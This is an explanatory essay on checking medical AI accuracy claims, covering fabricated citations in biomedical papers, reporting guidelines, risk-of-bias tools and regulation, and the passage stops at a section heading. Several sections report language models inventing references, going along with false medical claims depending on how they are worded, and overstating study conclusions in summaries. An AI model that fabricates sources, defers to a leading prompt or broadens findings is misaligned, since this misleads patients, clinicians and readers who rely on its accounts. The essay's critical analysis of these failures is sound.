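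The 30% has not been fully traced to its counts, because the later papers give percentages without the number of films missed, and PubMed, the main index of medical papers, has no abstract for either of Garland's papers. Confirming the figure would require the tables in the full 1959 paper. A cautious writer could still say that, in studies from the middle of the twentieth century, radiologists missed roughly 30% of abnormal chest films. A fair comparison would use an AI system's miss rate among abnormal films, ideally the same films. Comparing the 30% with the AI's overall error rate would unfairly favor the AI, as comparing the radiologists' 4% with the AI's miss rate would the radiologists.

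### References to papers that do not exist

Baethge and Jergas studied references to real papers. A language model can also produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, with a plausible title, real researchers' names and a recent date. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of such references as a letter in *The Lancet*. They used an automated system to examine 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026.

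According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), a system checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier. If a reference did not match the record for its identifier, the system searched for its title in four databases. It classed 4,046 references, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated because it did not find their titles in any of them.

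One in 24,000 references was fabricated, and one in 880 papers contained at least one fabricated reference. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. A writer can therefore make the problem look tiny or substantial by choosing which period to cover and whether to count references or papers. Quotation errors are still far more common, affecting about one in six quotations.

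The count of 4,046 fabricated references could be too high or too low. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 91% precision for the system, so perhaps 360 of the flagged references were not fabricated. The researchers did not estimate the system's sensitivity, so nobody knows how many fabricated references it missed. It also skipped references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper is especially likely to lack. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) cites a *Nature* estimate that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI.

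The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have started to appear. The audit can't show that AI caused the rise, and the researchers also list deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as possible causes.

The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that, by the time of the audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references. In one paper, 18 of 30 references were fake, and other authors had already cited some of them.

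CIDRAP's coverage of this audit also misreports it. It calls the letter a systematic review and says that 91% of 2,564 affected papers had one or two fabricated references. There were 2,810 affected papers, of which 2,564 (91%) had one or two. The letter, as CIDRAP quotes it, gives an error rate of about one in four for medical references. This is close to the 25.4% figure from 2015, which Baethge and Jergas have since recalculated.

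### How chatbots repeat false claims and broaden true ones

A chatbot can also repeat a claim that a user gives it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in which researchers gave nine language models more than a million prompts containing false medical claims. The prompts used real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, or short cases written by doctors. The researchers worded each case in several ways, from neutral to emotional or leading.

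One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance. The researchers concluded that a claim's wording often influenced the models more than its accuracy did. However, the announcement does not name the nine models or give any error rate, either overall or for hospital notes, so it does not show how common this weakness is. The prompts were also designed to expose it, as in the *BMJ Open* audit of chatbots.

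A model can mislead even when its source is sound. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- dropping the limits on who or what it applies to, so that a result for the study's participants becomes a general statement
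- changing the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

In one case, the original reported that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and omitted the doses and the 26-week period.

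The researchers asked the models to summarize 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. They gave some models a second prompt telling them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple prompt | Broad conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
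| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in most of the models that received both prompts, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made such conclusions less common.

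Several of the study's figures are easy to misread. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is the difference between LLaMA 3.3's 93% and the original abstracts' 20%. It counts broader wording, which is not always inaccurate. For example, changing "was associated" to "is associated" would count even if the association holds generally.

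The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as about 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions, but the 39 is an odds ratio. The summaries were actually about 4.5 times as likely to contain them (89% versus 20%). Odds are the share with a feature divided by the share without it, so they were 89 to 11 for the summaries and 20 to 80 for the abstracts. The ratio of these odds is about 32, and the researchers' statistical model raises it to 39.

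The same caution applies to the comparison with people. The summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of full articles had 4.85 times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. Press officers and journalists might have done worse than these experts.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on the leading models of late 2026. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones, but results among models available in the same month ranged from 31% to 89%, so they are a poor basis for predicting how the next generation will do. A follow-up paper, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), reports that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret unqualified statements such as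 "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A summary that seems harmless to a scientist may therefore suggest something broader to a patient.

### AI tools that check references

The *Lancet* audit is also the best evidence that software can help check references. It covered 97.1 million of them, too many to check by hand, and Topaz and colleagues used AI to distinguish invented titles from real ones that an author had abbreviated. They recommend that publishers run such checks before peer review.

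A check of this kind would find none of the errors in Baethge and Jergas's 17%, because those references lead to real papers. Detecting a quotation error requires comparing the claim with the source. Schneider and colleagues have built a collection of biomedical citations for training and testing software on this task, and in September 2025 they presented work on using large language models for it. Schneider's account gives no performance figures. An editor would need the sensitivity and positive predictive value of such a tool to judge it.

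## What researchers are expected to report

Finding the paper behind a figure helps only if the paper describes the measurement well enough for a reader to judge it. A reporting guideline is a checklist of what the paper must disclose. A risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions that reviewers use to decide how far to trust the result. The study design, such as a test on old records or a randomised trial, determines what the result can show.

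A well-reported study can still have a high risk of bias or fail to show whether patients benefit. If a team tests an AI on 40 hand-picked scans and fully describes how it chose them, the reporting is excellent but the risk of bias is high. Even with a fair selection of scans, the study could not show whether patients live longer.

### STARD-AI

STARD 2015, the 30-item checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues, applies to studies of any diagnostic test. It predates most medical AI and soon proved incomplete for AI papers. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021) mentions unclear descriptions of how researchers had prepared their data, unfamiliar performance measures, and the use of "validation" in several senses.

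The plan for an AI version of the STARD reporting guideline began with a literature search, a survey of 80 experts that drew more than 2,500 responses, and a discussion with patients and members of the public. A larger panel then rated the candidate items in a Delphi process, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's scores between rounds. An item went forward to a final meeting if at least 75% of the panel called it important or very important, and dropped out if at least 75% called it slightly important or not important at all. Staff of Google Health and DeepMind, whose products such a guideline covers, took part alongside journal editors, statisticians and the founder of STARD.

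The team hoped to release the guideline in the third quarter of 2021, but it came out in September 2025. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) report in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* that more than 240 people contributed to the Delphi process and that the guideline has 18 new or modified items. According to *AUDIT-AI*, the plan for a study of software that detects AI-written text, 14 of these are new and 4 are revised. The new items cover where the data came from, who labelled them, how the developers trained and tested the system, who is meant to use it, and whether outsiders can get the data and code.

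*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* contains all 40 numbered items. The ones below are the most useful for checking an accuracy figure.

| What authors must report (item number) | What "95% accurate" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Intended use and place in the workflow (3) | Is the AI for screening, for urgent cases or for second opinions? |
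| Source of the data (11) | Did the cases come from routine care, volunteers or a public dataset? |
| Training, test and external data, with sizes (15b) | How many cases were in the test, and were they separate from the training data? |
| Threshold, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance (15c) | Did they choose it after seeing the results? |
| Reference standard, and why they chose it (16a, 16b) | Did a biopsy decide who was ill, or another doctor's opinion? |
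| Unclear results and missing data (19, 20) | What happened to the scans the AI could not read? |
| Variation in accuracy, errors and fairness (21, 23) | Is the AI as accurate for women, older people or a different scanner? |
| Whether disease is as common as in the intended population (28) | Were half of the test patients ill, or one in 200? |
| Table of test results against the reference standard (30) | Is the 95% sensitivity, specificity or something else? |
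| Estimates with confidence intervals (31) | Could the true figure be 85%? |

Under item 1, authors must include at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract. The phrase "95% accurate" on its own meets at most part of that item.

Missing data can change an accuracy figure substantially. Suppose an AI receives 1,000 scans, rejects 100 as too blurred, and is right about 855 of the other 900. Its accuracy is 95% if the researchers leave out the rejected scans and 85.5% if they count them as failures. An overall figure can also hide lower accuracy in one group of patients. An AI that is right about 873 of 900 patients from one group and 77 of 100 from another is 95% accurate overall, but 77% accurate for the smaller group.

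The version of the AI is harder to find. Item 13 covers the version number of the software "used to engineer the index test", which could mean the AI model or the programming tools used to build it. The version may also appear under item 15a, where authors describe the index test in enough detail for others to repeat the study.

Researchers filled in the copy of the checklist cited above for their own study of an AI that analyses sound recordings. They entered where each item appears in their paper but left 9 of the 48 rows blank, including those for sample size, analysis of errors and fairness, funding, commercial interests, and access to data and code. Some of this may still be in the paper, since authors often declare funding in a separate note. A completed checklist is still a quick guide to what a paper probably lacks.

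### Guidelines for other kinds of study

*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026) found 27 guidelines published from 2020 to 2025 for reporting medical AI research. Five of them cover most of the studies behind well-known accuracy figures.

| Guideline | Year | Kind of study |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy of an AI system |
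| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Models that estimate a person's risk of having or developing a condition |
| TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | Development or testing of large language models |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early, small-scale use of an AI system in live care |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Randomised trials of an AI system |

A paper on the Epic sepsis model would follow TRIPOD+AI, because the model forecasts a condition. The choice of guideline is less clear for a chatbot that suggests diagnoses, and its developers might reasonably use both STARD-AI and TRIPOD-LLM.

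### Risk-of-bias tools

Most reviewers of diagnostic accuracy studies have used a tool called QUADAS-2. Its successor, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026, and the University of Bristol recommends it as the current version. Reviewers using it first describe the ideal study for their question, then judge the actual study on its participants, index test, target condition and analysis.

Reviewers now rate each estimate separately instead of the whole study, which is the most useful change for anyone checking a figure. In the MIT cough study, for example, the 98.5% sensitivity was based on official test results, but other figures relied partly on self-diagnosis. A single rating for the whole paper would have hidden this difference.

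QUADAS-3 is not specific to AI. A separate team published a plan for QUADAS-AI in 2024, but *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, a review from July 2026, still lists it as in development.

PROBAST+AI (2025) is the equivalent for prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The two sets produce separate ratings, so a badly built model can still have a trustworthy accuracy figure. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that a poor rating in any one of the four areas makes the overall rating poor.

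A bad rating does not prove that a figure is wrong, because reviewers can only rate what a paper discloses. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines’ Adherence in Nephrology* warns that a good study may receive a high risk-of-bias rating simply because its report left out details. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* chose the older PROBAST over the AI version because many of the papers it covered predated the newer tool, and the reviewers expected that tool's ratings to reflect missing information more than demonstrated bias.

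### What each study design can show

If a study is well reported and has a low risk of bias, its accuracy figure is a credible answer to the question the researchers tested. That question may be narrower than the one a hospital or patient has.

| Evidence | What it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or vignette score | The AI can solve written cases of this kind | How it does with real records and real users |
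| Retrospective test | How often the AI would have been right about past patients | Whether it does as well on new patients in routine care |
| External validation | Whether the accuracy holds at another hospital or in a later period | Whether staff would act on the results |
| Prospective study | Accuracy on patients as they arrive, with the information available then | Whether using the AI improves their health |
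| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do better with the AI than without it | Whether the same is true elsewhere, or of the next version |

The rows overlap because an external validation can also be prospective, like the test of the Epic model at four health systems. A randomised trial does not always belong in the last row. The participants in Bean and colleagues' randomised experiment with chatbots were not actually ill, so the experiment could not measure whether their health improved.

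Most published figures come from the first two rows. *Methodological quality of cardiac CT and MRI radiomics studies* found external validation in 21 of 154 studies of heart scans. *Machine learning applications in vascular neuroimaging*, a review on cognitive impairment and dementia, found it in less than 10% of studies. Prospective tests are even rarer. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of intensive-care patients with sepsis, only three of which reported a prospective test.

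### Why high accuracy need not improve outcomes

An accurate result helps a patient only if it arrives in time, gives the doctor new information and leads to a better treatment. Accuracy studies usually measure none of these. For instance, Dutta and colleagues' test of the sepsis model could not show whether the model's warnings would have saved anyone, because staff never saw them.

In the earlier screening example, an AI finds 48 of 60 cancers and wrongly flags 497 healthy people. Suppose doctors would have found 36 of the 48 just as early without it, so the AI adds 12. If three of those 12 patients never come back for follow-up, nine receive earlier treatment. If earlier treatment helps one in three, three people live longer. But if the follow-up tests seriously harm 1% of the 497 healthy people, about five are worse off.

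The AI's sensitivity is 80% regardless of how these later steps turn out. The same AI could do far more good than harm if the follow-up tests were safer or the treatment more effective. A less accurate system might help more patients if the cancers it found were ones doctors usually miss. A randomised trial carries more weight than a higher accuracy score because it measures the combined effect of all these steps.

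### How closely researchers follow the guidelines

STARD-AI is little more than a year old, and no review seems to have measured how well papers follow it. The best evidence on reporting in diagnostic AI concerns CLAIM, a 2020 checklist for AI in medical imaging. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) pools 18 reviews covering 993 studies and finds that papers reported an average of 63% of the applicable items.

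Some of the gaps are in the details needed to check a figure. In a closer analysis of 421 papers, at least half of those to which the item applied did not report:

- how the researchers handled missing data
- how they decided on the sample size
- the patients' characteristics in each part of the data
- estimates of accuracy with their precision
- an analysis of the cases the AI got wrong.

Compliance was higher in papers published after the checklist came out than in earlier ones, but it has not clearly improved since 2020.

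*Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compares abstracts of orthopaedic AI studies from the 18 months before and after TRIPOD+AI appeared.

| Reported in the abstract | Before (214 studies) | After (308 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| A performance measure | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Number of participants | 82.2% | 75.0% |
| Number of outcome events | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Confidence interval or similar | 18.7% | 16.6% |
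| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of the changes was statistically significant. Nearly every abstract had a performance figure, but only about one in six showed how precise it was. Singh alone scored the abstracts, and the full papers may contain more detail. Many of the later studies began before the guideline existed, so it is too early to conclude that TRIPOD+AI has failed.

In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) scored 74 reports of randomised trials of chatbots and other generative AI against CONSORT-AI. Only 23% fully reported the version of the AI, and none of the 72 that needed to explain how the researchers handled poor-quality input did so fully.

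The 23% includes only reports that met every applicable requirement, such as stating whether the version changed during the trial and whether earlier studies had used the same one. A paper that named its model precisely but omitted those details would not have qualified, so the share that named a version could be much higher.

Ko and colleagues also argue that some CONSORT-AI items do not fit generative AI. The checklist's developers were thinking of systems that read scans, for which a minimum image quality makes sense, but a chatbot accepts whatever a patient types. The checklist also lacks items that matter for chatbots, such as one for the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers).

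Reviews of other fields report very different percentages:

- *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* found average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 79%.
- *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found that 19 trials adequately reported 65% of the CONSORT-AI items.
- *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* found that 19 papers met 30% of the AI-specific items in DECIDE-AI.

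The checklists and scoring rules differ, so these figures are not evidence that heart researchers are more careful than eye researchers. A percentage also gives every item equal weight, so omitting the threshold lowers a paper's score no more than omitting a registration number. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system for that checklist, which should at least make future reviews easier to compare.

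### Objections to checklists

One objection is that a checklist rewards disclosure, not quality. The team with 40 hand-picked scans could complete every row. A completed row can also tell the reader little. For the item on how the AI was developed, *AUDIT-AI* records that the companies selling the detectors do not disclose this information. That entry is honest, but it does not help the reader check for overlap between training and test data.

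Guideline developers do not claim that a completed checklist proves a study is sound. Sounderajah and colleagues describe STARD-AI as a minimum set of reporting criteria that can help others evaluate a study's biases, and Vinay and colleagues note that TRIPOD-LLM is not a tool for appraising quality. Reporting is still useful, because readers have no reason to discount a result from 40 hand-picked scans unless they know the scans were hand-picked. The objection that a checklist doesn't establish quality is fair only against people who cite a completed one as proof.

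The other objection is that new guidelines appear faster than researchers adopt them. Of the 27 that Vinay and colleagues found, 18 date from 2024 or 2025. The count is approximate, since it includes PROBAST+AI, a risk-of-bias tool, and excludes anything behind a paywall. Only 9 of the 74 reports in Ko and colleagues' review cited CONSORT-AI, which had been available since 2020. Ko and colleagues nevertheless recommend another extension for generative AI. Vinay and colleagues point out that STARD-AI's length could also put authors off.

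Sounderajah and colleagues partly answered this in their 2021 plan, which presented STARD-AI as a complement to the guidelines for trials and prediction models, which need different information. That justifies a few guidelines, but it is harder to defend 27, several of which overlap.

Low use of reporting guidelines may depend less on how many exist than on who knows and enforces them. *Predicting non-muscle invasive bladder cancer outcomes using artificial intelligence* describes three eye-care trials that were published after CONSORT-AI and followed between 37% and 78% of it. None of the investigators had helped to write the guideline. Among three studies of a childhood kidney condition, the group that had developed the scoring tools scored highest. The review recommends that journals make the guidelines compulsory. Singh cites research in which compulsory checklists and editorial enforcement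 improved reporting more than publishing a guideline for voluntary use. According to the CLAIM review, however, radiology and medical imaging journals rarely require a guideline made for AI.

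## What regulators require of accuracy claims

Public bodies can keep a product off the market or take its maker to court, while journals can only ask authors for better reporting. But no public body checks every accuracy figure. The rules depend on whether the figure describes a medical device, appears in an advertisement or belongs to a tool inside hospital software, and each set of rules produces a different document that a reader can look up.

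| Rules | What they cover | What a reader may find | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device authorisation | Software intended to diagnose or treat disease | A public summary | In force |
| US advertising law | Claims that sell a product | A complaint or settlement, if there is a case | In force |
| EU AI Act, accuracy duties | High-risk systems, including many medical devices | Instructions for use | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
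| US disclosure rule for health-record software | Predictive tools supplied with certified software | A label available to the software's users | Ends on 28 December 2026 |

### What FDA clearance establishes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route instead. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show directly that the device is safe and effective.

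Of the 168 moderate-risk machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 94.6% went through 510(k) clearance and the rest through De Novo. Only 64.5% of the predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison in 510(k) clearance) used machine learning, so many AI devices entered the market by comparison with a product that did not.

Clearance means the FDA judged a device about as safe and effective as its predicate for a stated use. The agency may have examined accuracy tests to decide this, but it sets no minimum accuracy for AI devices in general and does not certify the figures in a company's advertisements. If a device is advertised as "FDA-cleared and 95% accurate", the clearance therefore supports the accuracy figure only if the 95% appears in the device's public summary, for the same version and the same use.

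### What the public summaries leave out

Researchers have counted several times how many of these summaries contain the basic figures. The percentages below are shares of all devices in each group.

| Reported in the summary | 691 devices cleared through 2023 | 903 devices cleared through August 2024 | 168 devices authorised in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 24.0% | 20.3% | 29.2% gave both |
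| Specificity | 22.0% | 19.5% | 29.2% gave both |
| Make-up of the test population | 4.5% gave demographic information | 16.1% gave data by sex, 13.0% covered age groups | 15.5% gave demographic data |

The published percentages for the 903 devices are higher, with 36.2% for sensitivity, because the researchers divided by only the 505 devices whose makers had reported a clinical performance study. The increase from the earlier 24.0% therefore doesn't show that the summaries improved. As a share of all devices, those with a sensitivity figure fell from 24.0% (166 of 691) to 20.3% (183 of 903), but this small drop doesn't mean much because the groups overlap and different people did the coding.

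A company may have measured its device's accuracy even if no figure is public. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the FDA's public documents omit most of the information in companies' applications. Some AI devices, such as software that sharpens an image without looking for disease, have no sensitivity to report. But for 218 of the 903 devices, about a quarter, the summary stated that no performance study had been done.

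Evidence about patients' health is much scarcer. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices "have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness". The underlying study, by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, linked devices to the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and to PubMed. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, 34 devices had a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

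"Have been evaluated" is a little too strong, because a search like this misses trials that were never registered or that appear only in another country's registry. Prospective studies appear in the summaries of 41 of the 903 devices, more than the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues found among 1,357. The broader finding is still convincing. Of the 34 registered trials, according to epocrates, 82% measured diagnostic accuracy or a similarly technical outcome, and manufacturers ran 94%.

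Recalls are a poor substitute for this evidence. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%) had a recall, on average 1.2 years after authorisation. Companies recall devices for many reasons, so the absence of a recall does not show that the other 95.2% are accurate.

### Advertising law and the Pieces settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising in the United States, requires companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. For health claims the FTC expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which means tests or studies that qualified experts have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their field accepts. The agency's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022) applies this standard to pills, diagnostic tests and health apps. An advertiser who cites a particular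 level of proof, such as "95% accurate in clinical trials", must have at least that level of proof.

In 2015, the FTC used this standard against the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two phone apps that claimed to assess the risk of melanoma from a photograph of a mole. The standard requires a company to have evidence for its claims but not to publish it, so a reader may never see the evidence unless a regulator brings a case.

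State attorneys general enforce similar laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' charts and drafted clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same rate written in two ways. At least four Texas hospitals received the software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

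Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. The state alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a definition of hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", which would cover many errors. The word "severe" limits the count to errors that someone judged serious. The rate also needs a unit. One severe error per 100,000 statements, for example, would be one per 5,000 summaries if a typical summary has 20 statements.

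A rate that low is also hard to demonstrate. If checkers examine n outputs and find no severe errors, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is roughly 3/n. To support "below 1 per 100,000", they would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors.

Pieces paid nothing but signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state. Mondaq's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* describes its main term as "clear and conspicuous" disclosure. If Pieces advertises such a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also tell customers about the product's limitations and known ways it could cause harm.

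Pieces denied wrongdoing and, according to Healthcare Dive, stood by its error rate. No court ruled on the matter, and the state did not offer its own rate. The settlement is good evidence that a regulator may challenge an unexplained accuracy figure, but it does not prove that the software hallucinated more often than advertised.

Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) presents the case as a first, and no second settlement over a medical AI's advertised error rate seems to have followed. The closest later case is outside medicine. In April 2025 the FTC announced a proposed order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general text because the company had trained it for academic writing. A medical AI tested on one kind of patient and sold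 for another would be open to the same complaint.

### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use each system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used. Writing "95% accurate" without naming the measure would not be enough. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number.

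Under the AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The two laws are meant to work together. Device law requires clinical evidence for the intended use and a description of performance in the instructions, and the AI Act adds specific requirements about metrics.

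The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, an amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* confirms that the second group includes medical devices.

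Lawmakers cited the need for technical standards as a reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's summary. They also let the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements in sectors whose own laws already contain similar requirements for AI. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among these sectors. Some requirements for diagnostic AI may therefore come from device law alone by 2028.

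### Labels for predictive tools in health records

Many hospital tools, such as sepsis alerts, come with the electronic record system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies such systems, and American hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These "source attributes" include the tool's training data, intended patients, validation method, performance and funding. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the result, often called a model card, to a nutrition label.

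In principle, a hospital could use such a label to find out how Epic had tested its sepsis model, instead of relying on a figure that outside researchers could trace only to a video call. But the label is for the software's users, and the rule never required developers to publish it.

On 26 October 2026 ONC released a final rule, HTI-5, that abolishes the label requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the labels are still compulsory in early December. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still ended the label requirement.

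The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings is the present value of all future savings, not an annual sum. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports savings of $108.1 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7%. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.544 billion, which matches the headline figure apart from rounding. Both figures cover the whole rule, including changes unrelated to AI, so neither shows what the labels cost.

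### Products outside these rules

Several of the best-known accuracy figures are for products that these rules did not require anyone to test. A general chatbot is usually not a medical device, because its maker does not offer it for diagnosis, even if millions of people use it that way. For the same reason, the EU's duties for medical AI do not normally apply to it. Advertising law still applies if the company promotes the chatbot with a health claim.

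Research prototypes are exempt while they remain research. No regulator had to approve MAI-DxO or the trained model in *ResidencyRL* before their developers published accuracy figures. The AI Act excludes systems developed solely for scientific research.

US law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. *Nonalgorithmic* notes that many decision-support tools in health records are outside FDA device review. Once the labels are removed, the only remaining federal requirement for those tools is a rule against discrimination.

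### Lighter or stricter rules

ONC argued for dropping the labels because clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the office saw no demonstrated clinical benefit. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several changes in HTI-5, but its statement does not mention the labels.

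A more general argument for lighter rules is that patients lose out when a good tool arrives late, and that a slow review may assess a model its maker has already replaced. For the devices authorised in 2024, the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) clearance and 372 days for the De Novo route. A randomised trial for every update would take far longer, and small companies would find it hardest to pay for.

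Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Some argued that the labels' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good answer to ONC's first point, because the labels can be useful to those staff even if few clinicians read them. ONC's point about the FDA is even weaker, because the FDA does not review many of these tools. Hospitals can demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital has little bargaining power over a large vendor, and every hospital would have to negotiate separately.

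Official checks can also produce figures that a company would have no reason to publish. In Texas, an AI in a Medicare pilot approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an advocacy group, obtained records about the pilot through a lawsuit.

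Much of the argument about cost concerns new tests and does not apply to publishing existing results. A company that has given the FDA an accuracy study already has the number of patients, the reference standard and the four cells of the two-by-two table. It could print them on half a page without revealing its code or training data. This would be inexpensive, would close much of the gap in the public summaries and would not delay any device.

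## The argument for tracing a figure, and the objections

Tracing a figure means following it back to its primary source and checking what the number there measures. The case for doing this has four premises:

1. An accuracy figure is informative only together with its conditions, such as the measure, the patients, the reference standard and the comparator.
2. Retellings often drop or change those conditions.
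3. The primary source usually states them, and a reader cannot recover them from a retelling that leaves them out.
4. Anyone who relies on a figure or repeats it should take care in proportion to what a mistake would cost.

Therefore, anyone who wants to rely on an accuracy figure or repeat it should trace it first, or else do without the number.

Because of the last clause, the conclusion doesn't require anyone to trace every figure they come across. Someone who hasn't traced "95% accurate" can still say nothing, or say that the company reports good results.

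### How well the premises hold

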